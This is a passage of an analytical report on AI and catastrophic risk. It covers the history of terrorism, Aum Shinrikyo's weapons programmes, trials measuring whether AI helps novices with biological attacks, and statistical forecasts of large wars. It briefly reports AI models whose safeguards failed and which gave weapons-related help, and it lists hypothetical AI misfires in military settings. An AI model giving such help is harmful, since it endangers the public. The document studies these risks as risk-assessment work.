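It therefore matters who controls the most widely used AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could choose which positions their models argue for. Developers could also make their models refuse to help with incitement, although propagandists could switch to open-weight models and remove the safeguards. A government that took control of a popular chatbot could change its answers for every user in a single update, much faster than the Nazis changed German radio.

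## Terrorism and access to more destructive means

An isolated attacker whom a chatbot has talked into killing still needs a way to do it. The expected yearly death toll from terrorism is the product of three numbers:

expected deaths = attempts × chance of success × deaths per success

The expected number of deaths from terrorism in a year is the number of attempts, multiplied by the probability that each succeeds and the average number of deaths per success. A thousand attempts, half of which succeed and kill two people each, would cause 1,000 deaths. One attempt a year with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people would cause the same number on average, although almost every year would pass without a death. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses this formula to assess how AI might affect catastrophic terrorism. The Federation of American Scientists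 uses a similar one, multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, and warns that AI may affect all three at once.

### Dynamite and the anarchists

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a safer explosive for mining and construction. His companies sold 11 tons of it that year and about 3,000 tons in 1874. Small groups could now obtain an explosive far more powerful than gunpowder.

In 1881, after several failed attempts, a Russian revolutionary group called People's Will killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb. Anarchists in other countries admired the attack and hoped that similar "propaganda of the deed" would inspire workers to revolt. In 1893 an anarchist threw two bombs into the audience at Barcelona's opera house. Only one exploded, and it killed about 20 people.

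That toll was unusually high. The historian Richard Bach Jensen estimated that anarchists killed only around 150 people outside Russia between 1880 and 1914, or four or five a year. They killed many of their most famous victims by older methods, stabbing the French president in 1894 and the Austrian empress in 1898, and shooting the Italian king in 1900 and the American president in 1901.

Russia had far more violence. The historian Anna Geifman estimates that revolutionaries of all kinds killed or wounded about 17,000 people there between 1901 and 1911. They had much the same weapons as anarchists elsewhere, but Russia also had a revolution in 1905 and many more people willing to attack officials. Dynamite let one attacker kill more people, and its fame may have encouraged some attempts, but the number of attempts seems to have depended more on politics.

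The deadliest consequences of an attack in this period came from governments' responses. In Sarajevo in June 1914, a Bosnian Serb nationalist threw a grenade at the heir to the Austrian throne and missed. Another member of his group later killed the heir and his wife with a pistol. Austria-Hungary used the attack as grounds for the war with Serbia that became the First World War. Counting only the direct victims of terrorism can therefore leave out nearly all the deaths that follow from it.

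### Waves of terrorism and cheap weapons

The political scientist David Rapoport argues that modern terrorism has come in four overlapping waves, each lasting roughly a generation and drawing on a different cause:

| Wave | Approximate dates | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Anarchist | 1880s–1920s | Assassinations, bombs |
| Anticolonial | 1920s–1960s | Attacks on police and soldiers |
| New Left | 1960s–1990s | Hijackings, kidnappings |
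| Religious | 1979 onwards | Suicide bombings |

In Rapoport's account, technology mainly helps a wave of terrorism spread. Telegraphs and newspapers carried news of anarchist attacks around the world within days, and attackers travelled by rail. Critics reply that nationalist, socialist and religious terrorism have all existed throughout the period, so the waves are less distinct than the table suggests. But the decline of anarchist terrorism supports Rapoport's emphasis on the causes terrorists fight for, because dynamite was still cheap and plentiful at the time.

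In *Power to the People* (2019), Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of terrorism, argues that terrorists rarely use the most advanced weapons. They adopt tools that are cheap and easy to get, use and carry, such as dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. Governments kept nuclear weapons to themselves, but they cannot do the same with a technology that millions of people buy for ordinary purposes. Cronin therefore expects terrorists to adopt commercial drones and AI as they did dynamite.

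Her cases are all technologies that terrorists did adopt, so they cannot show how often terrorists leave a cheap and dangerous technology unused. Cars and trucks were common for most of a century before terrorists regularly drove them into crowds. One such attack, in Nice in 2016, killed 86 people. Access makes an attack possible, but someone still has to think of it and want to carry it out.

### Aum Shinrikyo

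The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of whether a rich group with scientists can develop weapons of mass destruction. It grew out of a yoga studio in the 1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars running for parliament and won hardly any votes, and Asahara then decided to hasten the apocalypse through mass killing. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen writes in West Point's *CTC Sentinel* (2026) that its followers had donated hundreds of millions of dollars.

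Aum first tried biological weapons. Between 1990 and 1993, its members repeatedly released material they hoped would spread botulinum toxin or anthrax near targets including Japan's parliament and two American naval bases. As far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed nobody. One member fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. Bleek thinks Aum probably never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium, and would have struggled with the later steps needed for an attack even if it had.

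The cult had more success with sarin, a chemical nerve agent. Its first attempted sarin attack, against the leader of a rival religious group in March 1994, injured only the attackers. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, reports that an attack in the city of Matsumoto that June killed seven people, and one on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 and injured more than 5,500. One more victim of each attack died years later, bringing the death toll from the two attacks to 22.

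Aum therefore made many attempts, and most of them failed. Even the successful ones each killed fewer people than the Barcelona opera bombing a century earlier.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) used interviews with the cult's former leaders to find out why its chemical and biological programmes had different results. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the project, said in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Aum's chief biologist had trained with viruses and lacked that feel for bacteria. This kind of skill, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, is called tacit knowledge.

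Poor management also held the cult back. Its leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The police were slow to investigate, but even their occasional actions frightened the cult into suspending its weapons programmes several times.

The case is only partly reassuring, because Bleek attributes Aum's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and a more competent group might do better. The cult also kept trying for years. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, but he responded by putting more effort into chemical weapons. In their study for the think tank CNAS, Danzig and his colleagues compared dealing with such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but "some chambers are loaded" (quoted in CNAS, 2011).

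Later groups with more money and people did little better. At its height Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, but Bergen notes that its chemical weapons were crude. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, and a CIA officer who worked against the network recalled that the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not.

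### The anthrax letters and September 11

In 2001 someone with the skill to prepare anthrax spores posted letters containing them to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist in the US government's own biodefence programme. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

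Bergen compares Ivins with the gunman who killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. The gunman had no training from a terrorist group, yet he killed about ten times as many people as one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers. The comparison shows how deadly ordinary weapons are, but it is weaker evidence of what an expert could do, because the sender of the letters may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible. Some of the letters included an instruction to take an antibiotic.

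Weeks earlier, on September 11, 19 hijackers armed mainly with small knives had killed nearly 3,000 people. Airliners were an old technology by then. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* points out that the attackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack, in a new way. The plan also relied on passengers expecting the hijackers to land and negotiate. When passengers on the fourth plane learned what had happened to the others, they fought back, and the plane crashed in a field.

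As in 1914, the response killed many more people than the attack. Bergen argues that the anthrax letters strongly affected how President Bush saw the threat after September 11, because terrorists seemed to be using weapons of mass destruction on American soil. That fear contributed to the invasion of Iraq, which led to well over 100,000 violent deaths.

Fear also affected forecasts. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No terrorist attack with any of these weapons has yet killed 1,000 people.

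### How unusual September 11 was

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) examines whether the September 11 attack on New York was a freak event or whether the record of smaller attacks should have led people to expect one of that size. The attack killed about 2,750 people, more than five times as many as the next deadliest attack in the paper's data.

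Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed September 11, fitted a curve to the sizes of the attacks that killed at least ten people, and extended it to 2,749 deaths. To allow for chance, they repeated this on thousands of random resamples of the data. Attack sizes fit a power law with an exponent of about 2.4, so attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. Wars at least ten times as deadly are only about three times as rare. Terrorism is therefore less dominated by its largest events than war is, though its distribution is still heavy-tailed.

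Under the power law, each deadly attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of reaching the size of September 11. Over 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one that large was about 30%. Other curves that fit the data almost equally well gave estimates as low as 11%, and letting the power law start at a different size gave 35%. Clauset and Woodard conclude that September 11 was not a statistical outlier.

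The 11–35% range understates the uncertainty. The highest estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 18% to 67%, and estimating the chance separately for each type of weapon raised the overall chance to 56%. A larger share of attacks with weapons other than guns, knives and explosives were very deadly, but chemical and biological attacks were so rare that they added little to the total.

Clauset and Woodard also made forecasts for 2012–2021, based on how many deadly attacks there would be:

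| Deadly attacks per year | Chance of at least one attack of September 11 size |
|---|---|
| 400 | 4–12% |
| 2,000 | 19–46% |
| 10,000 | 64–94% |

No single attack in those years killed that many people by the usual counts. Islamic State's assault on the Yazidis, a religious minority in Iraq, caused about 3,100 deaths in August 2014 by one survey-based estimate, but databases do not list it as one attack. The group also shot dead more than 1,000 captured Iraqi recruits in June 2014. In October 2023, an attack led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel. In all three cases, the killers used ordinary weapons and belonged to organizations that controlled territory.

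The forecasts assume that future attacks will follow the same size distribution as past ones. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, objects to predicting rare events from history alone. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned whether attacks are independent, since a successful attack can inspire imitators or lead to tighter security. Clauset and Woodard accept that technology could change the distribution. If AI made a new kind of attack possible, the old data would be a very poor guide to how many people it could kill.

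### Terrorism in 2025

Terrorism currently kills far fewer people than war. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) counts 5,582 deaths in 2,944 incidents in 2025, or about two per incident. This was about 2% of the deaths from organized violence that Uppsala recorded for the year, although the two counts overlap and define violence differently. The toll was the lowest since 2007 and about half the peak of 10,882 in 2015. More than half of the 2025 deaths were in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara.

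Terrorism deaths in Western countries rose by 280% in 2025, but only to 57, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026). One or two attacks can multiply a total this small. Lone attackers carried out 93% of fatal attacks in the West over the past five years, and they were three times as likely to succeed as groups of plotters, probably because they had no accomplices who could give them away. This matters for AI because lone attackers can get advice from it without telling another person about the plot.

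### Testing whether AI helps novices

Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can do because of a technology. It is easy to exaggerate, because a chatbot's alarming answer may contain only information that a search engine would also have found. Researchers therefore compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

An early trial by RAND, published in January 2024, found no significant difference in how well teams with and without a language model planned a biological attack. But when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people using it scored 63% on a planning exercise about acquiring biological weapons, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. These company tests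 were small, and they graded written plans, which are much easier to produce than weapons.

Two studies from early 2026 suggest that AI can help novices solve biology problems on a computer much more than it helps them do laboratory work. Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The research organization Active Site had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks. Only about 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. A combined estimate put its chance of success on a task at 1.4 times the other group's, but the estimate was so uncertain that AI may have given no benefit.

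In the laboratory trial, as in the Aum case that Danzig and his colleagues studied, written advice did not replace practice. That result may not hold for long, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and today's are much more capable. The trial also lasted only eight weeks, while Aum worked on its weapons for years. And it measured how much AI helps a typical novice, whereas the danger comes mainly from a few unusually able and determined people.

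Small improvements can also compound if an attack has many steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 20% chance of success, and fails if any step fails. The overall chance of success is about 1 in 3,000. If AI doubled the chance at every step, the overall chance would rise 32-fold, to about 1 in 100. If it doubled the chance at only two steps, the overall chance would rise fourfold. AI's effect therefore depends heavily on whether it helps with the practical steps as well as the planning.

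Warnings from inside the industry have become stronger. Bergen reports that in June 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI warned that some AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures. He also describes a test of 27 AI models by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism. Fifteen gave information about weapons of mass destruction beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with planning an attack or making a weapon. Tests like these show that safeguards fail, but they don't measure whether a novice could have used the answers.

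Specialized models can also design biological molecules and whole viruses. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced 16 new viruses that AI had designed. None was dangerous to people, and some might be useful for killing harmful bacteria. The work still required experts and a well-equipped laboratory. In a 2022 experiment, a drug-discovery model listed thousands of potentially toxic chemicals, but Cronin noted that drug companies also generate huge lists of compounds and very few turn out to be usable.

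### Forecasts of epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Further testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already matched such a team, which most of the experts had not expected AI to do before 2030.

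Even if every such epidemic killed only the minimum 100,000, a rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would add about 1,200 expected deaths a year, roughly a fifth of the current toll from terrorism. A larger epidemic could add far more. But these forecasts are expert opinions about something that has never happened, and the experts' poor guess about the timing is a reason to be wary of their other numbers. The forecasts also cover epidemics caused by governments or laboratory accidents, not just terrorism.

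### Plots that used AI

Attackers already use AI, mostly for ordinary kinds of violence. Kempkey and colleagues cite a review of AI-assisted attacks and plots in 2025. These included the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, which killed only the bomber, and the New Orleans truck attack, which killed 14 people. Kempkey and colleagues found little evidence that AI made the attacks more effective than traditional methods. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) describes terrorists' adoption of generative AI as relatively slow. In Wells's view, no publicly known case involved an ability that would have been hard to get without AI.

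More recent evidence suggests that organized groups are learning to use AI. For a July 2026 study, which Bergen also describes, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of Islamic State had trained them in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction.

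The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* gives two general reasons for scepticism: terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and many of the predicted AI threats remain hypothetical. CSIS adds that a mistake can expose a whole network or invite retaliation, so terrorists have good reason to stay with guns, bombs and vehicles. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticize a tendency to picture extremists as quick and skilled users of every new technology and the authorities as slow.

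These are good reasons to expect most terrorism to change little, but they are weaker evidence about the worst attacks. Aum ignored cheap and reliable methods because it wanted to bring about an apocalypse. One such group could kill more people than all the groups that choose practical methods combined.

### Skills from war zones

Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars without great powers on both sides make catastrophic terrorism worse as AI advances. War zones can supply the practical experience that AI lacks. Fighters there learn to use equipment under pressure and avoid countermeasures, then take those skills elsewhere.

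Drone use provides some evidence of how quickly armed groups can learn. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. Reports from 2025 allege that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones, but, as Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge, this cannot explain the earlier growth in attacks. They also note that the skills known to have spread so far are human skills, not AI capabilities.

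They then judge how likely each factor in the formula is to rise as AI improves:

| Route | Attempts | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

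The terms come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "realistic possibility" means 40% to 50%, "likely" 55% to 75% and "highly likely" 80% to 90%. They describe how confident Kempkey and colleagues are that a factor will rise, not how much, so a "highly likely" increase in the chance of success could be tiny.

All the judgements also assume that armed groups get access to capable enough AI. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that more of these wars would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. The direction seems reasonable, but the table cannot show whether the increase would be large enough to worry about. They expect deaths per success to be the hardest factor to raise, because AI is still much better at planning an attack than at acquiring materials or carrying it out. They add that biological attacks could be an exception, because a RAND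 study from December 2025 raised more concern about AI's help with biological weapons than the 2024 trial had.

### Fearon's main worry

Fearon doubts that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he expects the greater danger to come from individuals and small groups with weapons that only states could once make. States have reasons not to use biological weapons, since their enemies might retaliate and a disease could spread to their own people. A lone attacker may not care about either risk. Fearon considers it obvious that if AI let anyone make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

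A rough calculation shows why wider access matters. Suppose one person in ten million would commit such an attack if they could, or about 800 people worldwide. If one person in 100,000 has the necessary skills, and skill is unrelated to motive, the chance that anyone has both is less than 1%. If AI gave the skills to one person in 100, about eight people would have both. They would still need materials and equipment, and would have to avoid the police.

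Skill and motive may be related. Bergen cites a study of 335 extremists of different kinds in which engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had gone to university. But Kempkey and colleagues note that groups that depend on locals for money and recruits have good reason to avoid indiscriminate killing. That restrains an insurgent army more than it restrains a lone attacker or an apocalyptic cult.

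Fearon's argument is strongest for contagious diseases. Aum's sarin could harm only people who came near it, so the cult would have needed far more sarin and a better way to spread it to kill thousands. A contagious disease could spread without further help from the attacker. Deaths per success in the formula would then depend mainly on the disease and on how well governments responded. But making such a disease requires the kind of laboratory skill that Aum lacked, and experts disagree about whether anyone could reliably design one.

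Fearon hopes that AI will also help scientists develop vaccines, and that China and the United States will cooperate, since neither gains from terrorists having these weapons. He expects this to be much harder than limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because the same biological research has enormous benefits and is difficult to monitor.

The experts in the 2025 survey were more optimistic about safeguards. They thought the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would fall back down from 1.5% to about 0.4% if AI developers kept their most capable models closed and protected, and companies that sell synthetic DNA also screened their orders and customers. Keeping models closed may only delay the risk, because open-weight models are just months behind the best public ones. Vaccine developers would need to work much faster to use that time well, since the first Covid-19 vaccines took about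 eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization.

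## Estimating the risk for a period of advanced AI

States have fought enough wars for forecasters to estimate a starting rate and then consider how much advanced AI might raise or lower it. This is harder for human-caused epidemics, which have very few past cases.

### From a century to a decade

Clauset's simulations, which drew war sizes from the wars of 1823–2003, gave a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, and so a 57% chance of avoiding one. If the risk is constant, the chance of avoiding one for a decade is the tenth root of 0.57, or 94.5%, which leaves a 5.5% chance of at least one. The hazard rate, the chance that such a war breaks out in a given year if none has yet, is about 0.56%.

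Suppose that AI multiplies this yearly risk by *k* for *t* years. The chance of at least one such war is then

1 − 0.57^(*kt*/100)

| Yearly risk | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the past | 2.8% | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| Doubled | 5.5% | 10.6% | 20% |
| Five times as high | 13% | 24% | 43% |
| Ten times as high | 24% | 43% | 68% |

The starting rate is uncertain because only one war in 181 years was that deadly. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true average could be anywhere from one every 33 years to one every 7,000, or a chance per decade between 0.1% and 26%. Clauset's fitted power law narrows this range by also using data on smaller wars. Moving its exponent of 1.53 up or down by its standard error of 0.07 gives a chance per decade of 2.6% or 7.6%. But this method assumes the largest wars follow the same curve as the others. About 5% per decade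 is a sensible place to start, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Even without a multiplier, the risk matters a great deal. About 73 million people died in the Second World War, so a 5.5% chance per decade of a war that deadly means about 4 million expected deaths per decade. Organized violence at its 2025 rate would kill about 2.4 million people in a decade.

### Risk per year or risk per unit of change

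To choose a multiplier, a forecaster has to decide what the risk of war depends on. Suppose AI brings a century of technological change in ten years. If the risk depends on calendar time, it is the usual 5.5% for those ten years. If it depends on the amount of technological change, it is 43%, the usual risk for a century.

Many causes of war, such as the death of a ruler, the fall of a government or a quarrel between old enemies, occur at a rate per year that has little to do with inventions. The French Wars of Religion, for example, followed a king's sudden death. The longer two nuclear powers face each other, the more chances they have to misread a false alarm.

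Clauset's data give some support to this view, because technology, trade and the number of states changed enormously while the rate of wars stayed about the same. Suppose that technology changed twice as fast after 1940 as before. Given the 19 large wars that began in 1823–1939, we would expect about 10 in 1940–2003 if risk depended on the time elapsed, and about 21 if it depended on the amount of technological change. Only five began, which counts against the idea that change itself brings war, unless something else held the number down. Nuclear weapons, which were part of that change, may have done so.

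The best argument for the other view is that people need time to understand new technology. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that leaders might not grasp the strategic implications of the latest inventions, let alone those due within the next year. With no similar situations to learn from, they could make large errors that looked reasonable at the time.

A paper from OpenAI suggests that the early Cold War is perhaps the closest precedent for AI. Governments needed decades of work, new disciplines and close cooperation with technical experts to adapt to nuclear weapons, and they still had near misses. The worst crises, over Berlin and Cuba, came within 17 years of the first atomic bomb, although the arsenals kept growing for more than twenty years afterwards. If every year had carried the same risk, we would expect severe crises to have been about as common later on. This supports the idea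 that unfamiliar technology is especially dangerous, but it is only one case, and the Berlin Wall and the hotline also helped to calm the rivalry.

Some writers argue that the harmful phases of technological transitions are getting shorter and more concentrated. In their account, farming left most people less healthy for about 10,000 years, and the worst effects of industrialization lasted about a century. If AI's harmful phase were a hundred times shorter than industrialization's, it would last about a year.

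Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and they concern disease and hard labour more than violence. Some technologies, such as vaccines, had no long harmful phase. A shorter phase is not necessarily more intense. One year at the historical rate of war carries a risk of 0.56%. The rate would have to rise a hundredfold for one year to be as dangerous as a century at the historical rate.

The truth probably lies between the two views. In a decade with ten times the usual pace of technological change, the chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War would be about 10% if a tenth of the risk depended on that pace, 17% if a quarter did and 27% if half did. The evidence from 1823 to 2003 points toward the smaller shares.

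However, nobody has a good measure of "a century of change". If AI speeds up invention tenfold but armies and ministries adopt the results only twice as fast, the relevant multiplier may be closer to two. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion therefore also supports a lower estimate.

Neither view gives a reason to slow AI down. If risk depends on time, the risk over the century is 43% at any speed of progress. If it depends on the amount of change, slower progress spreads the same risk over more years. Slowing down lowers the total risk only if each step of progress is safer when people have longer to adapt, as the bargaining model suggests. If that effect is strong, fitting a century of change into ten years could raise the total risk above 43%.

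### How large a war could be

The power law also provides a rough guide to size. Clauset's curve applies to wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, of which there were 51. With an exponent of 1.53, the chance that such a war is at least *m* times as large as the threshold is *m*^(−0.53):

| Size relative to the threshold | Battle deaths | Chance | Range with exponents of 1.46–1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
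| 10 times | 71,000 | 30% | 25–35% |
| 100 times | 706,000 | 9% | 6–12% |
| 1,000 times | 7.1 million | 2.6% | 1.6–4.2% |
| 10,000 times | 71 million | 0.8% | 0.4–1.4% |

Within the range of past wars, the curve works well. It predicts that about 25 of the 51 wars would pass 26,625 battle deaths, and 24 did.

The last row is much less reliable, because no recorded war has been that large. Taken literally, the curve also gives a nearly 2% chance per century of a war with more battle deaths than there are people alive, so it must bend downwards somewhere, but we cannot tell where from the 51 wars. The average number of battle deaths in a war past the threshold ranges from about 300,000, if no war can be larger than the Second World War, to about 5.6 million, if the limit is the world's population.

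Wars larger than any in the past might also kill people much faster. The deaths in the Second World War occurred over six years, while a large nuclear war could kill tens of millions of people in a day. Most of them would be civilians, whom the Correlates of War data leave out, so even a catastrophic nuclear war might add few deaths to the count on which Clauset's curve is based.

### Grilo's estimate of a slow decline

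Vasco Grilo, who writes about global risks, uses longer records to argue against the idea that technology makes conflict worse. Grilo estimates that yearly conflict deaths, as a share of world population, fell by about 24% per century (0.121 orders of magnitude) from 1400 to 2000, or about 80% over the whole period.

The downward trend in Grilo's data is real but very weak. It explains only about 8% of the variation between years and would lower the risk by less than 3% in a decade. Even if a century of progress took ten years and the risk fell by as much as the trend implies for a century, a doubling of the risk for other reasons would easily outweigh that fall.

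Grilo's method is also more informative about ordinary years than about the worst ones. A trend fitted to orders of magnitude gives a year of world war no more weight than a quiet year, although it may have a thousand times as many deaths. The trend can therefore show typical years becoming safer while the expected death toll rises. Like other long-run declines in violence, it also depends heavily on dividing deaths by population.

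Grilo adds that the record suggests conflicts are very unlikely to kill more than 1% of humanity in a single year, which is now more than 80 million people. That seems right for wars like those of the past. But the record is weak evidence about a large nuclear war, because Grilo's six centuries of data include only one year in which anyone used nuclear weapons, and only one country had them at the time.

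### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can account for factors that a historical rate leaves out, including AI. On the public forecasting website Metaculus, about 3,300 people have answered *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, and their combined forecast is 22%. The reasons they list for a lower risk include nuclear deterrence and globalization, and those for a higher risk include rising military spending and the approach of AGI. A smaller group of 406 gave a 10% chance in answer to *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Stevens, 2021).

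Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) conducted the most thorough survey on nuclear war, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predictions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Half of the participants spent nine hours or more on the study.

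These experts were more concerned about specific conflicts than about technology. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought that an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median participant thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple that risk. But the median forecast would not change if missile submarines became easier to detect.

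Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 on the chance, by 2050, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe on that scale.

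We can convert these forecasts into rough chances per decade by assuming that each risk is spread evenly over time:

| Source | Event | Forecast | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | War with as many battle deaths as the Second World War | 43% per century | 5.5% |
| Metaculus | "World War Three" | 22% before 2050 | About 10% |
| Stevens | War between the United States and Russia | 10% before 2050 | About 4% |
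| Williams and colleagues, experts | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people | 5% before 2045 | 2.5% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people | 1% before 2045 | 0.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI progress | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 5% by 2050 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow AI progress | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 1% by 2050 | 0.4% |

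The forecast events differ too much for a simple average. The Forecasting Research Institute's question, for example, also covers AI systems that attack people on their own initiative. But most of the war forecasts are within a factor of two of the historical rate, so forecasters as a group do not seem to expect a tenfold rise.

The same panel's forecasts for this century also hint at the size of the multiplier. With slow AI progress, the median expert put the chance of AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% and attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI, which implies a total risk of roughly 7%. With rapid progress, the median forecast for catastrophe from any cause was 15%. Combining medians this way is crude, but it suggests that experts expect rapid AI progress to about double the total risk. If the risk of war also about doubled, it would be about 11% per decade.

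Some survey results sound far more alarming because they give the share of respondents who expect an event, not the probability of that event. For *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists in late 2025. More than 40% of them expected a world war within ten years, and 22% expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons. If every respondent's estimate of the chance of a world war rose from 45% to 55%, the share expecting one would rise from zero to 100%. The survey shows how worried these specialists are, but its results cannot go in the table.

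The record of long-range forecasts is also a reason for caution. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) checked predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where expertise had not helped even with shorter forecasts. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 79 security experts gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but there was an 80% chance of that even if the estimate was right.

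Combining forecasts often improves accuracy. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, explain that this works best when the methods are diverse, so that their errors are not closely related. Forecasts of a world war draw on the same short history and often on the same news, so thousands of forecasters may make the same mistake.

Even a small risk can determine what a government should do. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes the debate among American officials during the Cuban missile crisis. Hawks wanted the option most likely to remove the missiles, even if it carried a small risk of disaster, while doves wanted the option with the lowest risk of nuclear war. A government choosing how fast to develop AI faces a similar trade-off, and the right choice could depend on whether the added risk is 1% or 10%.

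### Six routes from AI to war

Another way to estimate the risk is to list the ways AI could cause a war and judge each one. Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak did this in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which RAND has summarized. All six of their routes have some historical precedent:

| Route | Precedent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives a state an advantage that tempts it to attack | Ngāpuhi's muskets, 1818–25 | Repeated attacks on weaker tribes |
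| A state attacks to stop a rival from gaining an advantage | Germany, 1914 | One of several causes of a world war |
| AI makes aggression cheaper in lives and money | Colonial conquest in Africa | Rapid conquest |
| Leaders use a foreign war to distract people from upheaval at home | Argentina's invasion of the Falklands, 1982 | A short war |
| AI takes military action by accident | Soviet satellite false alarm, 1983 | No war |
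| AI gives leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice | Faulty intelligence before the invasion of Iraq, 2003 | War over weapons that did not exist |

The RAND researchers conclude that none of these routes is likely to cause a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and crisis hotlines reduce the risk further.

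These are good reasons to think that war is not the most likely outcome, but the risk could still be substantial. If each route had only a 1% chance per decade of leading to a major war, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did so would be about 6%. Adding this to the historical rate would give a total of about 11% per decade, the same as doubling the yearly risk.

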